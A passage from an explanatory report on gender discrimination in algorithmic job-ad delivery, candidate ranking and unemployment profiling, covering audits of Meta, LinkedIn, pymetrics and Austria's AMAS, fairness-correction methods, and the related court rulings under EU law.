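Facebook replied that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. The mix of men and women on the platform can't explain the pattern, because the advertisements for mechanics and for nursery nurses reached almost opposite audiences. The test counted viewers, not applicants, so it doesn't show how many women would have applied for the mechanic job. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to the American broadcaster KVIA.

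Two European equality bodies ruled on the practice in 2025. On 18 February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender, as reported in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the case. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it. It also said that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

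In a decision of 10 October, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It gave Meta three months to report how it would make job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options (NDTV, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

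In the United States, Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement to even out the delivery of housing advertisements, and it voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements. The settlement's metric is based on how much the people who see an advertisement differ from those who could have seen it. For gender, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each gender's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views. If women are half of the eligible audience but receive only 4% of the views, the mismatch is ½ × (0.46 + 0.46) = 0.46, so 46% of all views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

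Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical advertisements, one with the correction and one without. The correction brought the audiences closer to the target, but the corrected advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. Because the measure counts views, a platform can also improve its result without reaching more women, by repeatedly showing a vacancy to the same woman.

### Shortlists at a public agency in Barcelona

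Other systems rank people for recruiters. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, searches for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and its staff draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

Overall, women did about as well as men. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by type:

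| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's. Women's rate fell below that threshold relative to men's for full-time jobs and for jobs in the middle salary band. The vacancies that the agency matched with women also paid €1,147 a year less on average than those it matched with men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, staff shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

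Candidates' preferences could contribute to the full-time gap, although Galdón-Clavell argues that they can't explain it because staff, not candidates, choose the vacancies. Staff may leave a woman off a full-time shortlist because she has asked for part-time work, and the data don't include such requests. The data also lack qualifications and experience, and 24% of the records have no gender.

The audit also can't separate the software's effects from those of the staff who use it. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of when they do. The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the finding of near-equality in hiring rests on incomplete data. The gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period.

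### LinkedIn's recruiter search

In a survey of Dutch employers, 71% said they search for candidates directly on sites such as LinkedIn (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*). Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) tested LinkedIn's candidate search in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, using a recruiter subscription and without LinkedIn's knowledge.

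The researchers ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their own reading of 5,700 profiles in 95% of cases. With the cheap subscription, they could identify only people within three connections of the account holder on LinkedIn.

Their main measure compares women's share of the top places with their share of everyone the search returned:

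skew = log(share in the top places / share of all results)

A skew of zero means a group's share of the top places equals its share of all the results. If women are 40% of the results but hold five of the first 25 places (20%), the skew is log(0.5), or −0.69 with natural logarithms.

In nearly every detailed search, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, the first page of results. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th to the 100th place. Recruiters start at the top and may never reach page four, so women ranked further down gain little from a balanced list.

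In 2019, LinkedIn researchers published a method that keeps each gender's share at every point in the ranking close to its share of all the results. They reported an average skew of −0.011 in the top 100 for whichever gender was worse off. Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls at the end of each of the first four pages. Rounding explained only part of the shortfall at the very top, where women who make up 40% of the results can't fill exactly 40% of three places. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or its gender labels may differ from the auditors'.

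Women's rankings were also less stable. When the auditors repeated searches over five days, the share of women who had dropped out of the top 25 or top 50 since the first day was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men. The auditors could not tell whether those who dropped out had found a job or moved down the list.

The results don't show why women ranked lower. LinkedIn's score combines how well a person fits the search with how likely they are to answer a recruiter, and outsiders can't see either part. The audit also uses the search results as its baseline. If LinkedIn's first selection leaves out women whose last relevant job was years ago, they are missing from both the top ranks and the baseline, so the audit does not detect their exclusion.

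### Game-based tests at 156 employers

A career break does not directly affect an applicant's score on the tests sold by pymetrics, an American company. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the staff. If nearly all the chosen staff are men, the model could still learn a style of play more common among men.

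For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the company gave Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) its records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

The auditors applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, counting only statistically significant differences. Separate tests can reveal gaps that combined figures hide. In a hypothetical example, two employers each receive applications from 100 women and 100 men. The first employer's model recommends 30 women and 60 men, and the second's recommends 60 women and 30 men. The vendor's combined figures are 90 women and 90 men, a ratio of 1, although women who apply to the first employer are half as likely as men to be recommended.

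In the actual results, the models recommended women's applications almost as often as men's (55.1% versus 55.7%). Women's recommendation rate was below four-fifths of men's in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those with enough data, while men's was below four-fifths of women's in one. The 17 positions received 0.6% of women's applications. With equal rates, the models would have recommended about 1,200 more of them.

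Black applicants' overall ratio was 0.84, which passes the rule, but their ratio fell below the threshold in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Black women, the ratio fell below the threshold in 8.5% of positions, which received 44% of their applications. An audit that looked only at women as a whole would have missed these disparities.

Pymetrics tries to remove such differences before releasing a model, which may be why the gender gaps are small. But 52% of applicants had no recorded gender, and the data end with the recommendation, so they don't show which women the employers hired.

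## Methods for reducing the gap

Pymetrics tries to shrink differences between groups before it releases a model. A developer can do this in the training data, while fitting the model, or after the model has produced its ratings. Achterhold and colleagues tried all three approaches on the young Viennese job seekers from their AMAS audit. The uncorrected models had rated far more women than men as likely to find work.

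### Four corrections and where they act

**Reweighing** changes how much each past record counts when a computer fits the model. The weight is

weight = (share of people with that sex × share with that outcome) / share with both

The top line is the share one would expect if sex and outcome were unrelated. In the invented service with 100 women and 100 men, of whom 40 women and 60 men found work, the weights are:

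| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who found work | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Women who did not | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |
| Men who found work | 60 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |
| Men who did not | 40 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted records, half of each sex finds work. In the Viennese data, a larger share of women than men had found jobs, so the weights were reversed, at 0.85 for women who found work and 1.15 for men who did. Reweighing requires the developer to fit the model again, so it cannot repair a finished equation such as the one AMS published.

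**Learned fair representations** replace each person's features with measures of how closely the person resembles a few artificial profiles, called prototypes. An algorithm chooses prototypes that women and men resemble equally on average, that preserve the original information, and that predict the outcome. Achterhold and colleagues used five prototypes and weighted these three aims 2, 0.1 and 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to the recoded data. A job seeker would find it hard to dispute a score based on her resemblance to artificial profiles.

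**Constrained regression** keeps the features but limits the link between sex and score during fitting. It restricts the covariance between sex and the sum *z* that the model converts into a probability. With two groups, this is

covariance = *w*(1 − *w*) × (women's average sum − men's average sum)

where *w* is the share of women. A covariance of zero therefore means equal average sums. It does not mean that equal shares of women and men pass a threshold of 66%, because one group's scores may be more spread out. Reweighing has the same weakness.

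**Equalised-odds adjustment** leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its ratings afterwards, separately for each group. Suppose a model rates 60% of the women who find work as likely to find it, and 30% of the women who don't. For men the figures are 40% and 20%. If the agency keeps a random two thirds of women's favourable ratings and reverses the rest, the women's figures also become 40% and 20%. This makes the error rates equal, but one in three women with a favourable rating loses it by chance.

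### What the corrections did in Vienna

The differences in this table are women's rate minus men's, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Missed cases among people who stayed out of work | Parity difference | Difference in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AMAS model | 67% | 50% | 7% | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, equalised-odds adjustment | 64% | 38% | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| Plain regression | 69% | 55% | 13% | 30 | 23 |
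| Reweighing | 66% | 48% | 11% | 10 | 9 |
| Fair representations | 64% | 43% | 19% | 9 | 6 |
| Constrained regression | 66% | 49% | 13% | 12 | 0 |
| Regression, equalised-odds adjustment | 65% | 45% | 17% | 3 | 3 |

Every method narrowed the gap. Reweighing cut the plain regression's parity difference from 0.30 to 0.10, close to the actual difference of 0.09 between women's and men's success rates. The equalised-odds adjustment cut the parity difference to 0.03.

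Achterhold and colleagues are too generous in concluding that most of the methods improved fairness without compromising performance. None of the corrected models beat the 67% accuracy achieved by rating nobody as likely to find work. Constrained regression also lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.56, not far above guessing, although the article's text gives a range of 0.63 to 0.65 for all the models.

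The adjusted AMAS model did worst, as the researchers acknowledge. Its precision of 38% is barely above the 33% that a lottery would achieve. Approximate head counts that fit the published rates show how the adjustment closed the gap:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Rated likely to find work, before | 18 | 2 |
| of these, missed cases | 10 | 0 |
| Rated likely to find work, after | 11 | 13 |
| of these, missed cases | 7 | 8 |

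Three fewer women who needed help would have gone without it, but eight more men who needed it would have missed out, raising the total number of missed cases from ten to fifteen. The model became more equal mostly by getting worse for men.

The parity difference also nearly vanished, because when error rates are equal across groups, it shrinks as a model gets worse at distinguishing people who find work from those who don't. After the adjustment, the model gave a favourable rating to 13% of people who found work and 11% of those who didn't.

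Reweighing best supports the researchers' conclusion. Compared with the plain regression, it lowered the AUC by only 0.01 and reduced missed cases. But it identified only 22% of the people who would get a job, down from 31%. The test group was so small that three percentage points of accuracy represent only six people, and another random split of the sample might rank the methods differently.

The plain regression is also a slightly odd starting point because Achterhold and colleagues fitted it as if half the sample had found work, to stop it from rating almost everybody as unlikely to find work. This raises all the scores, and by a rough calculation a score of 66% corresponds to a real chance of about 50%. The regression and the AMAS model therefore had different thresholds in practice.

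A fifth method, which changes only ratings close to the 66% threshold, had no effect because so few people scored near it. The researchers could not identify which people or weights the successful methods had changed, so an agency using those methods would struggle to explain to a particular woman why her rating had changed.

### Fairer scores and the employment gap

A correction can equalise ratings without changing who ends up in work. Zezulka and Genin tested this by simulating the steps from the score to the programme to long-term unemployment. They used the 2003 Swiss records from the German-speaking cantons and removed people who had found a job before they could plausibly have started a programme. They fitted the models on half of the remaining 64,296 people and used the other half for the simulation.

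The forecast depends on the same assumptions as the toy model, including complete records, equally effective programmes and an unchanged mix of people who register. The Swiss records are more complete than most because they include caseworkers' opinions of their clients' prospects. The assumption that programmes stay equally effective is doubtful when the simulation multiplies the number of places by five. If a computer course helps mainly by putting one applicant ahead of another, it will help less once many applicants have taken it.

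Zezulka and Genin first estimated each person's risk of long-term unemployment under each of six programmes and under none. Computer courses and vocational training each lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by 5. Job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. The two most effective programmes were small. In the simulated half of the data, 446 people had taken a computer course and 423 vocational training, compared with 5,868 in job search programmes.

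They then calculated ordinary risk scores and two corrected sets, one adjusted towards statistical parity and the other towards equal opportunity. Equal opportunity here means that, among people who will become long-term unemployed, the model correctly flags the same share of women as of men. For each set they drew up a Flemish-style list, which put people at the highest risk first, and an Austrian-style list, which put people at medium risk first. People on the list received either a random available programme or the one with the best estimated effect for them.

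| Rule | Long-term unemployed | Gender gap, ordinary scores | Gender gap, parity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignment | 41.4% | 3.9 points | – |
| Flemish-style, random programme | 40.0% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Flemish-style, best programme | 38.6% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Austrian-style, random programme | 40.2% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Austrian-style, best programme | 38.6% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| **With five times as many places** | | | |
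| Flemish-style, random programme | 38.3% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Flemish-style, best programme | 34.6% | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Austrian-style, random programme | 38.3% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Austrian-style, best programme | 34.6% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The totals are for ordinary scores. Equal-opportunity scores left gaps as large as the parity scores did, or slightly larger.

Women in these data actually were at higher risk than men, so the parity rule has to understate women's risk to make their scores more like men's. This moves women down the list. Both sexes then get roughly equal numbers of places in the effective programmes and improve by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same.

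With five times as many places, the Flemish-style list and the best programme for each person, women's rate fell by 8.5 points (from 43.6% to 35.1%) and men's by 5.5 (from 39.7% to 34.2%) when ordinary scores were used, so the gap shrank by 3 points. With parity scores, women's rate fell by 7.6 points and men's by 6.4, so the gap shrank by just over 1 point.

Zezulka and Genin's tables don't support their further claim that the fairness rules undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall. At the actual number of places, total long-term unemployment under each policy was the same with all three sets of scores, and with five times as many places it differed by at most 0.1 points. The rules did change who remained unemployed, but only slightly at the actual number of places. Under the Flemish-style list with the best programmes, parity scores left roughly 60 more women and 70 fewer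 men in long-term unemployment, out of 32,148 people.

Choosing the right programme had a much larger effect on total long-term unemployment, lowering it by about 1.5 percentage points with the actual number of places and by 3.7 points with five times as many. Giving priority to people at medium risk was no more efficient than giving priority to those at highest risk, which is further evidence against the reasoning behind the Austrian plan.

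When help goes to people with poor prospects, a parity rule takes places from whichever sex has the poorer prospects. In the Swiss data that was women, but among the young Viennese it was men, so a parity rule there would have moved help towards women.

Assuming that the mix of people stays the same also leaves out a possible advantage of fairer rules. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied decisions that change the people who return to be judged again. For instance, when an employer hires a returning mother, she gains recent experience that strengthens her next application. If accepting borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them in a better state for the decision-maker than rejecting them would, a policy that gives fairness more weight can end up better for both sides. This holds for a rule that never lowers any group's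 acceptance rate. A rule that equalises the groups may accept fewer people from the advantaged group, and then the gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed the loss on the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues illustrate this with credit scores, so it is not yet known how often hiring meets the condition. They also warn that a decision-maker who counts only classification errors may see fewer of them because applicants have become less qualified.

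### Choosing programmes by expected benefit

Parity rules adjust a risk score that an agency may not need. If it can estimate how each person would fare in each programme, it can assign places directly, and it can decide openly how much priority to give people with poor prospects. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, do this with the same Swiss data. Their rule looks for the assignment that maximises the sum, over all job seekers, of

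*m*^(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *m* is a person's predicted months in employment under the assigned option and *e* sets the aversion to inequality. At *e* = 0 every extra month counts the same. As *e* rises, a month counts for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise work little. (At *e* = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of *m*.)

Suppose one course place is left. A woman would work 5 months without it and 7 with it, and a man would work 20 months without it and 23 with it. At *e* = 0 the man gets the place, because he gains 3 months of work and she gains 2. At *e* = 0.5 his gain counts as 2√23 − 2√20 = 0.65 and hers as 2√7 − 2√5 = 0.82, so the woman gets the place.

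Körtner and Bach capped each programme at its actual capacity. The table shows the average gain in months of employment compared with assigning no one to a programme.

| | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Quarter with the poorest prospects | 1.91 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| Women | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Men | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The extra weight helped people with poor prospects and lowered the average gain only slightly. It did almost nothing for women as a group, because their predicted prospects were too similar to men's for a rule based on individual prospects to separate the two groups. Women already gained more than men when the rule maximised total employment, and the weight widened the difference only by reducing men's gains. The weight had a much larger effect on foreign citizens whose native language was not German, French or Italian.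 Their average gain rose from 1.09 to 1.47 months, while everyone else's fell from 0.84 to 0.64.

How much the average gain falls depends on who benefits from the programmes. In these data, vocational training added 6.4 months of employment for the quarter of job seekers with the poorest prospects and nothing for the quarter with the best. The WIFO evaluation of Austrian training found larger gains in the middle group. When Körtner and Bach simulated programmes that mostly helped people with good prospects, moving from *e* = 0 to *e* = 1 reduced the average gain by 23%, compared with 2% when programmes mostly helped people with poor prospects.

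*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* also uses the Swiss data. Its goal is to make the choice of programme independent of sex and nationality, using short decision trees that a caseworker could read. The method replaces a person's age, past earnings and qualifications with their rank on each within their own group. A Swiss woman who out-earned 30% of Swiss women is then treated like a Swiss man who out-earned 30% of Swiss men.

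The researchers measured the link between group and programme on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The link was 0.46 when the tree's features included sex and nationality. Removing those two features lowered it to 0.27, and using the ranks lowered it to about 0.08. Average employment stayed at about 17.9 out of 31 months in all three cases.

Fairness brought no apparent loss here because there was almost nothing to lose. Sending everyone on a computer course would also have produced 17.9 months, only about a day less than the best of the trees. The simulation has no limits on places and gives every person a programme, whereas only about a quarter of them had one in reality. When good courses are scarce, as they were in the Swiss records, the loss from such a rule could be much larger.

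### How reliable the estimated benefits are

An agency cannot check an estimated benefit against what happened, as it can with a risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes benefit as much harder to estimate than risk.

Both Zezulka and Genin and Körtner and Bach start from a prediction for each person and programme. For people who took the programme, they correct it:

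corrected value = predicted outcome + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / probability of taking the programme

Only about 1.4% of the people in Zezulka and Genin's simulation had taken a computer course. Suppose a woman took the course despite having only a 1.4% probability of doing so, had a predicted risk of 30%, and became long-term unemployed. Her corrected value would be 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.014, or about 50, even though a risk cannot exceed 1. Such values make sense only as averages over many people. The researchers smooth them with a further model, but data on a few hundred participants contain limited information about groups such as married women over 45 who worked part-time.

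Neither study fully accounts for this uncertainty. Körtner and Bach state that their narrow margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the fitted models. Both studies also use the same estimates to choose a programme and to judge the choice. If two programmes are equally good for a woman and chance makes one look two months better, the rule will pick that one and the estimated gain will include those two months.

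Other evidence is mixed. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Harrer and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a better allocation of people to programmes in Germany would add about 37 days of regular employment over three years. But it would have sent most people to a programme, more than job centres could pay for. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised trial, ranked one subgroup by how much a form of support was expected to help them. The effect on re-employment was 5 percentage points larger in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.3).

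Targeting people by risk is not a safe substitute for targeting them by benefit either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that in an American profiling study, the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much a programme helped. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that targeting by risk tends to work better than a lottery, and that targeting by benefit would do much better if the estimates were accurate. Real datasets often contain too little information to estimate benefit accurately.

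A second problem is that past assignment was not random, and more data would not fix this. Suppose a course has no effect, and 60% of motivated people and 40% of others find work. If three quarters of participants but only a quarter of non-participants are motivated, 55% of participants and 45% of non-participants will find work, and the course will appear to add 10 percentage points.

For mothers, the missing information is probably childcare. The Swiss features include marital status but not children or childcare. A woman without a nursery place may be less likely both to take a course and to find a job. If so, a model without childcare data will overestimate how much the course helps.

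If Belgian caseworkers had matched people to programmes well, each programme should have worked best for its own participants. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) found only one clear difference in 30 statistical comparisons, and it went in the opposite direction. The paper concludes that caseworkers did not send people to the programmes that would help them most. The estimates could still be distorted, however, because caseworkers who can't tell who will benefit may still favour people who seem motivated.

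### Correcting for sex by using sex

All of these group corrections require data on sex, but at different stages. Reweighing and constrained regression need it to fit the model, but the finished equation can leave it out. The equalised-odds adjustment needs it for every new decision. A man and a woman with the same score can then receive different ratings because of their sex, and two women with the same score can receive different ratings by chance.

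The readable trees in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* make the difference in treatment explicit. They first divide people by sex and nationality, then apply separate cutoffs for age, earnings and qualifications to each group. The researchers defend this as the way to give the groups equal access. A man may call it unequal treatment if he is denied a course that a woman with the same earnings would get. About 5% of people would lose employment and another 5% would gain it, compared with a tree that merely drops sex and nationality. Women make up more than half of those who would lose employment and more than half of those who would gain it.

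Körtner and Bach's weight depends only on predicted months in employment, so it avoids separate cutoffs. The predictions themselves still use sex as a feature. An agency could remove it, but the estimates would then miss any difference in how well a programme works for women and men with otherwise identical records.

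## Accuracy as a defence, and what the law allows

AMS thought that accurate scores needed no correction, so it did not correct its scores for sex. It said the scores captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The Austrian Academy of Sciences quotes Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, as saying that the system took this reality into account but that "logically it cannot discriminate itself".

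The argument is that women have worse chances of finding work than men with similar records, that the scores describe those chances accurately, and that an agency that knows them can target its support better, which also helps women. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Whether the scores describe reality

The records show worse job chances for many women, especially mothers, but not for all women. AMS told the Ombud that being a woman lowered the chances in most starting situations, though some of its weights for women were positive. A negative weight does not prove that employers treat women worse.

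AMS used hit rates as evidence of the model's accuracy, but even a perfect hit rate would only show that the model predicts the outcome its designers picked. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* makes the broader objection that the system approximates the current labour market from data, characteristics and methods that people chose, and that those choices reflect their values. Two accurate models can even score the same mother differently if one predicts days in work and the other predicts long-term unemployment.

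Critics also object that a score applies a group's average to an individual. Every forecast does this, including a caseworker's hunch, but the objection is stronger for sex than for most other features used in a model. A woman can't change her sex, and it is partly a proxy for things the agency could ask her about, such as whether she has childcare in the afternoon.

### Whether accurate scores improve support

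AMS told the Ombud that its principle was to give more intensive support to people with poorer chances. Parts of its plan followed this principle. External counselling centres for the low group were to offer at least twice as much contact as the agency's own advisers, and AMS wanted to pay higher wage subsidies for people with poorer long-term chances.

Places in employment projects and intensive courses for skilled trades were to depend on whether an adviser or counselling centre expected the job seeker to succeed. AMS admitted that low chances could exclude people from some offers. In April 2019 it was still debating whether to use the scores within its programmes for women. It wondered whether a course for returners would only delay women with high scores, and whether training women with low scores for technical trades made sense if they were unlikely to get such jobs.

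An accurate score would justify these exclusions only if people with low scores gained less from the programmes. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the Austrian model published by WIFO, found no systematic evidence that they did. AMS may therefore have predicted many women's chances of finding work correctly but still chosen the wrong people to help.

### The best case for including sex

Accuracy is a much stronger defence for an agency that gives the most help to people with the poorest prospects. Suppose an agency has 100 training places for 100 women and 100 men whose records are identical apart from sex. Without help, 40 of the women and 60 of the men would find work.

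| | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women's score | 40% | 50% |
| Men's score | 60% | 50% |
| Places for women | 100 | 50 |
| Places for men | 0 | 50 |
| Places for women who would stay out of work | 60 | 30 |
| Places for men who would stay out of work | 0 | 20 |

If the scores leave out sex, they are all equal and the agency has to draw lots. Including sex raises the number of places that go to people who need them from 50 to 60, and doubles the number of women in need who get one. An agency that removed sex to be fair would therefore withhold help from women. The parity-adjusted scores in the Swiss simulation had a similar but weaker effect.

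Even under the Austrian plan, a deduction could keep a woman near the upper threshold in the well-supported middle group, so critics were wrong to treat every deduction as a loss of support. They had a better case at the lower threshold, where a deduction could move a woman out of that group.

The table also shows that this approach gives no places to the 40 men who would stay out of work, because the model has no information about them except that they are men, who usually do better. An agency could avoid some of these errors by asking about childcare or health. It could also favour women openly through a spending target, as AMS already did, without lowering anyone's score. None of this helps an employer who ranks applicants, because a lower score then only makes a woman less likely to get the job.

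### Five years of litigation

The Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020 (on 16 August according to the later judgment, 19 August according to press reports). The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. AMS wanted to make the system compulsory for its advisers on the same day.

The authority gave two main reasons. It argued that the law described AMS's tasks but did not authorise it to create new information about people by profiling them. It also argued that the system breached Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. AMS's internal rules left the final decision to the adviser, but the authority replied that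 nobody outside AMS could enforce those rules and that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

On 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that the law on AMS allowed the agency to use these data to assess people's prospects, and that a computer weighting the facts added nothing beyond what a human assessor would add. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had warned that advisers with little time would copy the score, but the court treated this as a separate question it did not have to decide.

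The authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the EU's Court of Justice to rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks refused almost everyone with a poor score. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it.

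Two weeks later, on 21 December, the Supreme Administrative Court, or Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set aside the ruling that had favoured AMS. It agreed with AMS that the law described the agency's task and listed the data clearly enough to provide a legal basis, and that helping people into work was an important enough public interest to justify using health data. But the court had no doubt that AMAS was profiling, and it did not accept that an adviser's final say, like a bank's final say on a loan, was enough to rule out a breach of Article 22.

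The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reasoned that AMS's training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be the decisive factor. The lower court had not established what other information advisers used or how much it counted. If the score was decisive, AMAS would be illegal unless a legal provision specifically allowed such decisions and protected the people affected. The law on AMS contained no such provision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore sent the case back for a hearing.

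On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining the adviser's role. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the court found that advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing their prospects. Advisers could see the reasons for a score, ask a colleague whether it was plausible, and change the job seeker's group themselves. The system could not overwrite their correction, and AMS monitored how often they made changes. The court called their involvement substantive. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that AMS's advisers would treat the score as decisive.

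That finding rests mainly on rules, training and a pilot. AMAS never became compulsory, so nobody could observe how busy advisers would have used it after three years. AMS did give advisers a script for talking to clients, which had them explain that "my assessment always counts more than the computer". It also planned an extra round of tests and interviews before an adviser could move someone down to the low group. In its letter to the Ombud, AMS mentions no such check for people the model itself had placed there.

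The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still seek an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Achterhold and colleagues describe the case as pending, but their study predates this outcome.

The victory came too late to help AMS, which had deleted everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020. Kopf said the deletion destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. He rules out reviving the system in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* and says an agency would probably now use AI instead of regression.

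The litigation did not settle whether AMAS discriminated against women. The ban rested on the legal basis and Article 22 of the GDPR, and the courts reviewed it on those grounds. The GDPR has stricter rules for certain sensitive data, such as health and ethnic origin, but not for sex. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore applied the stricter test to the health data and not to the weight for women. The court found the system compatible with data protection law, but AMS can't cite that ruling as proof that the deduction of 0.14 complied with equality law.

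### Direct discrimination and the sex variable

Directive 2006/54, the main EU law on sex discrimination at work, covers access to employment and vocational training, among other things. It defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably on grounds of sex than someone of the other sex in a comparable situation. An employer can justify direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a theatre casting a male role.

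A simple way to test a model is to change only the sex in a person's file. Suppose AMAS's unpublished long-term equation also deducted 0.14 for women. A man with a long-term score of 26% would be in the middle group, while a woman with the same record would score 23% and fall into the low group. If she lost a place in an expensive programme as a result, she would have a strong claim that AMS had treated her less favourably because of her sex.

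Catherine Barnard, a professor of law at Cambridge, thought the Austrian system probably breached the directive. She told Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, that the adviser's discretion "would be no defense". Miriam Kullmann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business also saw no way to justify the system. These were opinions given to a journalist, not rulings, but Barnard's point shows why the 2025 judgment settles so little. A decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because an adviser has real discretion, and still be discriminatory.

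AMS told the Ombud that any unequal treatment would be indirect and permitted. It said that its system reconciled two legal duties, to promote equal opportunities and to spend money effectively. Effectiveness can justify indirect discrimination but not, as a rule, direct discrimination. AMS's claim that the treatment would be indirect is hard to defend because the model includes sex itself.

The same test can also support a claim by a man. With a sum of 0.75 in the published short-term equation, he would score 68% and be placed in the high group, while an otherwise identical woman would score 65% and keep her access to courses. AMS would have to defend this difference as positive action, which EU law allows within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar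 rule that allowed a man to be chosen if his individual circumstances justified it.

A third case, *Lommers* (2002), comes closest to AMAS's treatment of care. A Dutch ministry had too few subsidised nursery places and reserved them for its female staff. The Court of Justice accepted this on condition that men who looked after their children alone had access on the same terms. AMAS counted care obligations only for women, so a father with sole care could end up in the high group and lose access to courses that a mother would keep. *Lommers* suggests that a court would find this hard to accept as positive action, unless advisers reliably corrected it.

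### Insurance premiums and accurate statistics

The Court of Justice considered accurate statistics about women and men in *Test-Achats* (case C-236/09), brought by a Belgian consumer organisation. Directive 2004/113, on goods and services, banned insurers from charging women and men different premiums because of their sex. But it permitted member states to allow an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had relevant and accurate data. Belgium had used the exception for life insurance.

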